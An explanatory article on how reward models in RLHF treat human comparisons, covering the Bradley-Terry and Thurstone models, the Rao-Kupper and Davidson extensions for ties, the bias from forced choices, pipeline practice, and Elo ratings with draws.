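# Ties, preference strength and intransitive judgments in reward learning

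## What does a reward model assume about a human comparison?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. A reward model, which gives each answer a single score, learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained using the scores. The standard statistical model linking scores to choices does not allow ties, does not account for how strongly the person preferred the winner, and cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

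How much this matters depends on whether people's judgments contain usable information about ties, preference strength and cycles, whether a richer statistical model can represent that information, and whether training with that model produces a better language model. The third may not hold even if the first two do. It is easy to mistake evidence on one of these points for evidence on another.

### From a label to a trained model

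The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons of its answers from people or from an AI judge (a language model asked which of two answers is better) and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Then they train the language model, now usually called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

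The last step needs to limit how far the policy moves from a reference model, normally the model from the first step, because a reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it learned from. In the usual objective, as given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), training maximises the policy's average reward minus a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

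RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards from a program that checks the answer instead of human comparisons. When they do train on preferences, Lambert reports that most still use the 1950s statistical model described below.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, the score. The training data contain only winners and losers, not correct scores, so fitting the model requires a theory of how a judge's choice depends on the worth of the two answers.

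### The noisy judge

Suppose that each answer $i$ has a fixed value $r_i$, and that a judge who reads it feels a value $r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The judge picks the answer with the higher felt value. Then A beats B exactly when

$$\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B .$$

The chance of this depends on the shape of the noise and on the difference between the two scores, the reward gap. Now let the noise terms be independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference of two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives

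$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal A's reward minus B's. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had found the same formula in the late 1920s while rating chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

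Training picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$, that means minimising the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) .$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It drops to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if the loser does. The gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to the probability the reward model assigned to the wrong outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest gradients. If 60 of 100 judges choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(60/40)$, about 0.41. If only one judge compares the pair and chooses A, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it further.

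In reward modelling, a given answer usually appears in only one comparison, so its score can't be estimated from its own wins and losses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same Bradley-Terry formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, over 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model instead learns by regression which features of a text are associated with winning, and conflicting labels on similar texts keep the differences between scores finite.

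Sun and colleagues also spell out what the formula implies about annotators. Each answer has one true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then chooses without further error. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. This last condition is a strong one because it implies that annotators disagree as much when comparing two sums as when comparing two poems.

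### Thurstone's version

The idea of a fluctuating felt value comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed it for things as different as lifted weights, shades of grey and specimens of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens on several occasions does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to build a scale. Felt values vary around a mean in a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the means are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the correlation between the two fluctuations $\rho$, then

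$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of the first specimen. The simplest version, his Case V, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the standard deviations equal. Taking that common standard deviation as the unit leaves $S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$. A 60% majority then puts two specimens 0.36 units apart. "The Thurstone model" usually means this case.

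The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models differ only in the noise they assume. Hamilton and colleagues explain why either might hold. If a sensation is the average of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of them, the limit is typically the Gumbel, which gives Bradley-Terry. The choice matters little in practice. Stretching one curve horizontally by a factor of about 1.7 keeps it within one percentage point of the other, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a guide to statistical software, notes that Bradley-Terry has the advantage of a formula that a computer can evaluate directly, without an integral.

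Thurstone's law first applied to a single observer who judges each pair many times. To extend it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, as RLHF routinely does, he also had to assume that felt values are normally distributed across the group. He thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices". If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, the distribution of felt values has two peaks, and a single mean describes neither half.

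### What the scores measure

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict identical comparisons if they differ only by some function of the prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for a different prompt scores 1, that is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better answer to its prompt. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the data determine only the reward gaps within each prompt. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons across prompts too. The ambiguity does not harm the policy, since Rafailov and colleagues show that both reward functions lead to the same best policy. This makes sense because a policy chooses only among answers to a given prompt.

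The size of the unit matters more. Doubling both every value and the spread of the noise would leave all choices unchanged, so choices cannot reveal the two separately. Modellers fix the spread by convention, and a reward gap of 1 then means that judges choose the higher-valued option 73% of the time. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a quantity the data cannot identify still exists, and he describes the extremes, where infinite noise makes every option equally likely to win and no noise means the better one always wins. Thurstone looked back on his law in *The Measurement of Value* and called its unit "frankly subjective".

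If careful experts and a hurried crowd label the same answers, the experts will agree with each other more. The reward model fitted to their labels will therefore have wider gaps between rewards, even if both groups see the same difference in quality between the answers. Under the penalised objective, doubling every gap has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so more consistent labels push the policy further from the reference model unless someone raises $\beta$ to compensate.

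### Training without a separate reward model

Many experiments on ties and preference strength skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It starts from a known result about the penalised objective: the best policy $\pi$ gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that would require a sum over all possible answers. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains is the implicit reward gap,

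$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

and DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of $r_w - r_l$. The language model's own probabilities then act as the scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser has an implicit gap of 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted 53% preference. Since DPO is the same model of the judge in different variables, it inherits the same restrictions.

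### Why log-odds must add up

The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Because gaps are log-odds, the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The odds of A beating C must then be 2.25 to 1, so A must win 69% of the time. The Thurstone model has a similar rule, but adds points on the normal curve instead of log-odds. Its predictions are close to those of the log-odds rule until the majorities become large.

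| A beats B, and B beats C | Bradley-Terry: A beats C | Thurstone: A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

Human preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, even when they contain no cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but A to C only 55% of the time, perhaps because A and C differ in many ways that people weigh differently. The order is clearly A, B, C. But with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict 55%, 55% and 60%, which puts the largest margin between A and C, the pair on which judges were most evenly split.

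A different noise curve would not fix this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad family of models built on score differences, including Thurstone's, that all have a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In return, the model can describe the 45 pairs formed by ten answers with nine free numbers, rather than a separate probability for each pair.

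Cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, are the extreme case. Scores can't represent such a cycle, because if $r_A$ exceeds $r_B$ and $r_B$ exceeds $r_C$, then $r_A$ exceeds $r_C$. The Bradley-Terry model allows a few noisy votes to form a cycle by chance, but it excludes intransitive preferences, in which the underlying probabilities themselves form a cycle. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, which no set of scores can reproduce, however much data one collects.

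"Much better" and "slightly better" both enter the loss as a win, so preference strength could affect the scores only through how reliably people choose. Reliability is a poor measure of preference strength. Nearly everyone will pick the answer without the spelling mistake, though few would care much. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a short paper on Thurstone's law, works out a case with three specimens, A, B and C, whose felt values are increasingly variable. The step from B to C is one and a half times the step from A to B, yet observers notice each of them 71% of the time. A model that assumes the same noise for every answer would treat the two steps as equal.

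The derivation excludes ties. When felt values vary continuously, two of them coincide with probability zero, so the Bradley-Terry model divides all the probability between "A wins" and "B wins". A predicted 50% means that the two verdicts are equally likely, not that the judge will decline to choose. Developers whose annotators report ties must therefore discard those labels, forbid them, or convert them into wins by some rule of their own. Thurstone restricted his law to experiments that allowed no "equal" judgments. The law treats every positive difference in felt value as a verdict for the first specimen, though he thought this "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences.

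## How can a preference model make room for ties?

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley-Terry model long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper assumed that judges declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is small. In 1970, Roger Davidson added a tie as a third outcome without changing the odds between the other two. Each model adds one parameter to Bradley-Terry, and their predictions are close for well-matched answers, but they lead to different conclusions about what goes wrong when a developer discards ties.

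### A threshold of perception

Write $d = r_A - r_B$ for the reward gap. A Bradley-Terry judge picks A whenever the felt difference, $d$ plus logistic noise, is above zero, however slightly. Rao and Kupper doubted that judges are so sensitive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace their argument: a judge's senses may be too blunt to register a small difference, so the model needs a "threshold of sensory perception", $\alpha$. The judge chooses A if the felt difference is above $\alpha$, chooses B if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

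$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A}},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\nu e^{r_A})} .$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ sets the threshold, which is $\log \nu$ on the reward scale. At $\nu = 1$ the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two answers of equal value tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, so they tie half the time when $\nu = 3$. The threshold is then $\log 3$, about 1.10, which is the reward gap at which a Bradley-Terry judge would pick the better answer 75% of the time.

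Before Rao and Kupper's paper, a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), applied the threshold idea to Thurstone's Gaussian noise. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and the unit is the standard deviation of the felt difference, A wins with probability $\Phi(d-t)$, B wins with probability $\Phi(-d-t)$, and the judge declares a tie when the felt difference lies between $-t$ and $t$. The thesis criticized existing methods, some of which did not let judges declare a tie, while others ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random. All of these practices are still used in training language models. Glenn and Herbert David published a Gaussian model with ties in 1960 (listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's bibliography).

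The same construction works for other noise curves. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) presents the general form, in which the threshold is estimated along with the strengths, and notes that the estimated threshold is zero for a tournament without ties. This is a problem for preference data if annotators had no way to report a tie, because their labels then contain no information about the threshold, and anyone who wants to allow for it later has to guess its size. More thresholds on the same scale would separate "slightly better" from "much better", and *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) treats models with ties as special cases of such a scheme.

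### Keeping the odds intact

Rao and Kupper's threshold changes the odds between A and B. When A's reward is higher by 1, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers A by 2.7 to 1. With $\nu = 3$, the verdicts that are not ties favour A by 4.4 to 1. The odds rise because the threshold turns narrow wins into ties, and a larger share of B's wins are narrow. A keeps about 65% of the wins it would have had without the tie option, while B keeps only 41%.

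Davidson wanted to avoid this. He began with the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, by which the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. If people choose tea over coffee by two to one, they should still do so after someone adds juice to the menu. For comparisons of answers, it means that a "tie" button should take votes from A and B in proportion, so that

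$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = e^{d},$$

exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The axiom leaves open how often ties occur. Davidson added the assumption that the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \text{ wins})\,P(B \text{ wins})} .$$

The geometric mean of the two win probabilities is large when they are balanced and small when either is close to zero. If A and B each win 40% of the time, it is 0.40, but if A wins 79% of the time and B wins 1%, it is 0.09.

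The rest is algebra. By the axiom, $P(B \text{ wins})$ is $e^{-d}$ times $P(A \text{ wins})$, so the geometric mean is $e^{-d/2}$ times $P(A \text{ wins})$. The three probabilities must sum to one, which gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-d}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}} .$$

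Here $\nu$ is the ratio of ties to decisive verdicts when the two answers are equally good. There are no ties at $\nu = 0$, and equally good answers tie half the time at $\nu = 1$, so a value of 1 in Davidson's model corresponds to 3 in Rao and Kupper's. Some writers leave out the factor of 2, which doubles the parameter for the same model. Edwards (2025) does this in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, and points out that when $\nu = 1$ in the notation used here, the denominator becomes a perfect square and $P(A \text{ wins})$ equals $\sigma(d/2)^2$. It is as if the judge made two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the reward gap, and named a winner only when both agreed.

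The choice of model makes little difference for answers of similar quality. The table shows the probability of a tie when both parameters are set so that equally good answers tie half the time.

| Reward gap | Tie, Rao-Kupper ($\nu=3$) | Tie, Davidson ($\nu=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

As the gap between two answers grows, the tie probability falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's. This is because Rao and Kupper's tie probability equals $\nu^2 - 1$ times the product of the two win probabilities, while Davidson's is proportional to the square root of that product. To see which model better suits a group of annotators, a developer can count how often the annotators call a tie when one answer is clearly better.

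Either model can be trained on ties by using, as the loss for each pair, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the judge's verdict. For a decisive verdict, the Rao-Kupper loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \alpha)$. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the threshold acting as a margin, so the winner needs a lead larger by $\alpha$ to reach the same loss. For a tie, both losses are lowest when the two scores are equal. Chen and colleagues observe that the Rao-Kupper loss pulls the scores of tied answers together more strongly than the Davidson loss does. With the parameters in the table and a score gap of 2, the gradient with respect to the gap is 0.67 for Rao-Kupper and 0.23 for Davidson.

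Both models depend only on the difference between the scores, $d$. DPO's implicit reward gap can therefore replace $d$, and Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPO this way.

### Should ties affect the estimated gap?

Under Davidson's assumption, if two players meet only each other, their estimated gap depends on the ratio of wins to losses and not on how often they drew. Herbert David, who co-authored the Gaussian model, thought this questionable. In Edwards's example, one player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws. The estimated strength ratio is 2, a gap of 0.69. In a second match of 72 games, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. Counting a draw as half a point, as chess does, the score is again 48 to 24, but Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 4, a gap of 1.39. Edwards finds this undesirable because a long run of draws seems to be evidence that the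 players are close. Rao and Kupper's model partly accounts for the draws, giving a ratio of about 2.5 for the second match.

Davidson's model looks better when more players are involved. In a balanced tournament, where every pair meets equally often, its estimated strengths always rank players by total score, with a draw counted as half a win. Edwards relays Davidson's point that the Rao-Kupper model does not always do this. The advantage matters in a chess tournament, but it matters less for reward models, because most answers appear in a single comparison and the comparisons are nothing like a balanced tournament.

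Edwards tries replacing Davidson's first assumption with one in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores, counting a draw as half a point. Estimating the strengths and the tie parameter together can then produce a ranking that contradicts the scores in a balanced tournament with three or more players. He therefore recommends estimating strengths first, with each draw as half a win, and then fitting the tie parameter. On this view, splitting ties introduces no error because it is part of the definition of strength.

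The dispute is partly about how to define a reward gap. It could represent the odds among decisive verdicts, or the share of points an answer can expect to collect. These definitions agree unless there are ties, so the claim that some treatment of ties "biases" the gap makes sense only once we've chosen a definition.

Both classical models also assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between two items. In chess this is false. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games between players in international tournaments whose ratings differed by no more than 200 points. For a given rating difference, draws were more likely when the two players' average rating was higher, probably because strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. His remedy amounts to a Davidson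 model whose tie parameter grows with the pair's average strength $m$:

$$2\nu \;\text{ becomes }\; e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 m} .$$

He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019, along with a term for the advantage of playing white. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Ignoring white's advantage, the formula gives a 24% chance of a draw between two evenly matched players of average strength, and 28% if both are 2 units stronger, or roughly 350 rating points. The change is modest, but the model fitted much better than the version with a constant tie parameter.

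Letting ties depend on Glickman's average $m$ would be natural for answers too, since a judge has no reason to prefer one of two flawless solutions to a sum. But adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt would then change $m$, and with it the predicted verdicts. That would break DPO, because the prompt-only term that normally cancels out of the reward gap would remain in the average.

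Baker and Scarf (2020) draw each competitor's performance from a discrete distribution, chiefly the geometric, instead of a continuous one, so two performances can be exactly equal. They illustrate the method with test match cricket. Edwards also describes a model by Robin Hankin in which an imaginary third player, the "draw monster", wins whenever a game is drawn. Hankin wanted to study whether Soviet players had agreed draws among themselves, and ties of that kind don't depend on anyone's threshold of perception.

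### Three ways to treat the same ties

Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 1, and a very large number of judges compare them, with ties allowed. A developer can fit a model that includes ties, drop the ties and fit Bradley-Terry to the remaining judgments, or assign each tie to A or B by coin toss and fit Bradley-Terry to all the judgments. The table shows the results when the judges follow each of the two models.

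| How the judges behave | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap, ties modelled correctly | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu=3$ | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, $\nu=1$ | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The dropped column is the logarithm of wins over losses. For the Rao-Kupper judges that is $\log(0.475/0.109)$, or 1.47, so the developer overestimates the gap by almost half. In the split column, half the ties go to each side, so A gets 0.683 of the verdicts and B gets 0.317, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.77.

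If the judges follow Davidson's model, dropping ties does not bias the estimated gap, whatever the value of the tie parameter. This follows from Luce's axiom, under which the odds between A and B are the same with and without the tie option. The estimate does get noisier, because 47% of the labels are gone. More data would fix that, but no amount of data would bring the 1.47 down to 1. A developer who has not checked which tie model is true therefore cannot know whether dropping ties only wastes labels or also distorts the estimate.

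Splitting the ties shrinks the gap under both models. With Davidson judges and $\nu = 1$, it halves every gap exactly. This error is surprisingly mild because it affects the best policy in the same way as doubling the penalty constant $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ may therefore correct the error without noticing it.

Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties stretches gaps unevenly. With $\nu = 3$, it multiplies very small gaps by 1.5 but never adds more than 1.10 to a large one, so no single change to $\beta$ can undo it. The stretched gaps also don't sum correctly, since two successive gaps of 1 each become 1.47, but the combined gap of 2 becomes 2.80 instead of 2.94. This discrepancy is small, but it means a Bradley-Terry model can't fit the remaining data perfectly, even if the original judges' values were perfectly consistent.

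Modelling the ties can also give a wrong answer, because the developer can choose the wrong model. Davidson's model, fitted to the Rao-Kupper judges in the table, gives a gap of 1.47, the same as dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's model, fitted to the Davidson judges, gives 0.67. Neither mistake would be visible in the fit to this one pair, because both models match the data exactly. Each model has two numbers to adjust, the gap and the tie parameter, and the frequencies of wins, ties and losses contain only two free numbers. To find out which model is wrong, the developer needs a collection of pairs with different gaps and a shared tie parameter.

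### The bias from forced choices

Many annotators have no option to report a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects a reward model if the annotators' real judgments follow the Rao-Kupper model. They assume that an annotator who feels a tie but has to name a winner picks either answer with equal probability, which makes the forced choice equivalent to the coin toss in the previous example.

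Their first theorem states what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such labels if it has unlimited data and enough flexibility. Its predicted chance that A wins will equal the true chance of a win plus half the true chance of a tie. Setting $\sigma(\hat d)$ equal to that sum and solving for the learned gap $\hat d$ gives the second theorem:

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}} .$$

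The logarithm is the bias. It is negative when $d$ is positive and positive when $d$ is negative, so it always draws the gap towards zero. It is also bounded:

$$|\hat d - d| \le \log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu} .$$

For $\nu = 3$ and a true gap of 1, the bias is $-0.23$, which gives the 0.77 found above. The bound is 0.51 for $\nu = 3$, 0.96 for $\nu = 5$, and 1.62 for $\nu = 10$.

Because the bias is bounded, it matters little when one answer is far better, and it is largest relative to the gap when the answers are close. Near zero, the learned gap is the true gap multiplied by $4\nu/(1+\nu)^2$, which is 0.75 for $\nu = 3$ and 0.56 for $\nu = 5$. Liu and colleagues argue that close pairs are common. They cite earlier work in which ten reward models scored pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations labelled for the AI company Anthropic. The average gap was between $-0.6$ and 2.94 for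 83.6% of the pairs. In one pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. There is no obvious reason to prefer either.

A reward model with this bias still gives the better answer the higher score, so a test that only counts correctly predicted winners may not reveal the bias. But the bias distorts the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when training balances a higher reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distortion may not be large in practice. When Liu and colleagues simulated judges with known rewards, a model with ties came closer to the true gaps than Bradley-Terry did, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

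The theorem depends heavily on its two assumptions. If the judges follow Davidson's model instead, there is no bound. With Davidson's parameter at 1, forced choices halve every gap, so a true gap of 6 becomes 3 and a true gap of 10 becomes 5.

The assumption of random choice is harder to accept, because it fits poorly with the reasoning behind the Rao-Kupper model, in which a judge who declares a tie still feels a small difference. Someone who has to choose might follow that faint inclination. If every annotator did so perfectly, the forced choices would depend only on whether the felt difference was above or below zero, which is the Bradley-Terry model, and there would be no bias. Real annotators could fall anywhere between random choice and this extreme. An experiment could show where a given group falls by letting them declare ties and then asking them to pick a winner in the tied pairs.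 For a true gap of 1 and $\nu = 3$, A would win half of the ties under random choice and 62% if annotators followed their inclination perfectly.

Since each learned gap corresponds to exactly one true gap, Liu and colleagues propose correcting the bias during training by solving the formula for the true gap. This requires a value of $\nu$, which cannot be estimated from forced choices. They tried values of 2, 5 and 10.

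### What training pipelines have done with ties

Early work on learning rewards from human comparisons did let people report ties. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. An equal pair entered the training data with a label of one half for each clip, which makes its loss

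$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d) .$$

The loss for a half-and-half label is the average of the losses for "A wins" and "B wins". Half-and-half labels therefore have the same effect, on average, as tossing a coin for each tie, including shrinking the gaps, but without the coin's random noise. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, at a gap of zero, because the Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome that could be given a high probability.

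In some of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a program replaced the human judge and chose whichever clip scored more points in the game. In games where points are rare, often neither clip scored, which made the pair a tie. The researchers noted that the reward model still learned a good deal from these ties, as long as they were not too common.

The pairs that contractors could not compare were left out of the data. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object that leaving them out treats the inability to choose as a failure of the judge. In their view, being unable to choose can be a sensible response to a real conflict, such as one between speed and safety in driving, and they give it a separate label from indifference.

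Forced choice became the convention in work on language models, and Liu and colleagues describe conventional preference datasets as not allowing ties. Some developers collect finer labels and then discard the close pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models chose a winner and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The list has no option for a tie. The developers then used pairs in the top two categories for both reward model training and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar answers.

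This goes further than dropping ties, since it also removes judgments in which the annotator slightly preferred one answer. If the four categories reflect the size of the felt difference, the procedure amounts to taking a Rao-Kupper model with a high threshold and deleting every judgment inside it. The formulas then predict inflated gaps, and the inflation grows with the threshold, up to a limit at which every gap doubles. If Davidson's model describes the annotators better, dropping ties causes no such inflation, but his model has no category for the slight preferences that were dropped with them.

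Other pipelines avoid ties by choosing which pairs to use. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 language models sampled several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst for DPO. This method rarely produces close pairs. Chen and colleagues call such selection wasteful because developers pay for comparisons and then discard many of them. However, they also found that ordinary DPO did worse when they added tied pairs to its data.

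Practice in 2026 is still mixed. *RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons to train world models, which predict how an environment will develop. Its judge is a program that prefers whichever of two predictions is closer to what happened, and it declares a tie only when both have exactly the same error. The method leaves ties out by default. Including them with labels of one half had small and inconsistent effects across three test environments, and most of the differences fell within the confidence intervals from five runs. Unlike a person, this judge detects any difference in error, however small, so the result is weak evidence about human ties.

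*Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for fast video generation, trains its reward model with the Rao-Kupper loss, which it calls "Bradley-Terry with ties", because, it says, the ordinary loss often produces sizeable gaps between videos that people consider tied. It sets the tie parameter to 5, at which two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. In Glickman's chess data, evenly matched players of average strength drew about a quarter of their games, which corresponds to a Rao-Kupper parameter of only 1.6. Chen and colleagues chose 3 because they assumed that equal answers tie half the time. With tie labels, one can estimate the parameter together with the scores, as Glickman did for chess, instead of assuming a value.

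## Does a tie mean that two answers are equally good?

In both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's, training on a tie moves the scores of the two answers closer together. This makes sense if people call a tie because the answers are about equally good, but less sense if they usually have some other reason. Chess organisers faced the same question long before AI developers did, since a rating system has to account for drawn games.

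### What a draw does to a rating

Arpad Elo proposed his rating system for chess players in the late 1950s. After a game between A and B, A's rating changes by the rule

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(s-E), \qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

where $s$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, $E$ is the score that A's rating predicts, and $K$ is the largest possible change. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $K=24$, a player rated 1600 who draws with one rated 1400 had an expected score of 0.76, and so loses 6.2 points to the weaker player. A draw between players with equal ratings changes nothing.

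The formula for $E$ is Bradley-Terry in other units. If every game has a winner, each update is a small gradient step towards the ratings that make the results most probable. Draws are harder to interpret, because Elo gave no formula for how likely they are. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which formula the half point implies. Write $d$ for the rating gap in units that make $E=\sigma(d)$. The two Bradley-Terry probabilities sum to one, and squaring that sum gives

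$$\sigma(d)^2 + 2\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d) + \sigma(-d)^2 = 1 .$$

If the three terms are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, the loss function is $-2\log\sigma(d)$ for a win and $-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$ plus a constant for a draw. Apart from the constant, these are twice the Bradley-Terry losses for labels of 1 and ½, so the gradient steps are Elo's updates, with the factor of 2 absorbed into $K$.

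These are the probabilities from Davidson's model, with the tie parameter $\nu$ fixed at 1 and a gap of $2d$. Anyone who counts a draw as half a win therefore assumes that equal players draw half their games. The 1600 player above would win 58% of games against the 1400 player and draw 37%. The doubled gap also explains why splitting the ties of Davidson judges with $\nu=1$ halved every gap in the previous section.

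Few sports have that many draws. In the ten seasons of English Premier League football that Szczecinski and Djebbi studied, about a quarter of matches ended level. Their adjustable version of Elo replaces $E$ with the expected score under Davidson's model,

$$F=\frac{e^{d/2}+\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

which is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Setting $\nu=1$ gives ordinary Elo on the doubled scale. If a fraction $p$ of games are draws, a reasonable setting is $p/(1-p)$, or about one third for the Premier League. The benefit was modest. It showed mainly in seasons with few draws, such as 2013–14, when only 17% of matches were drawn.

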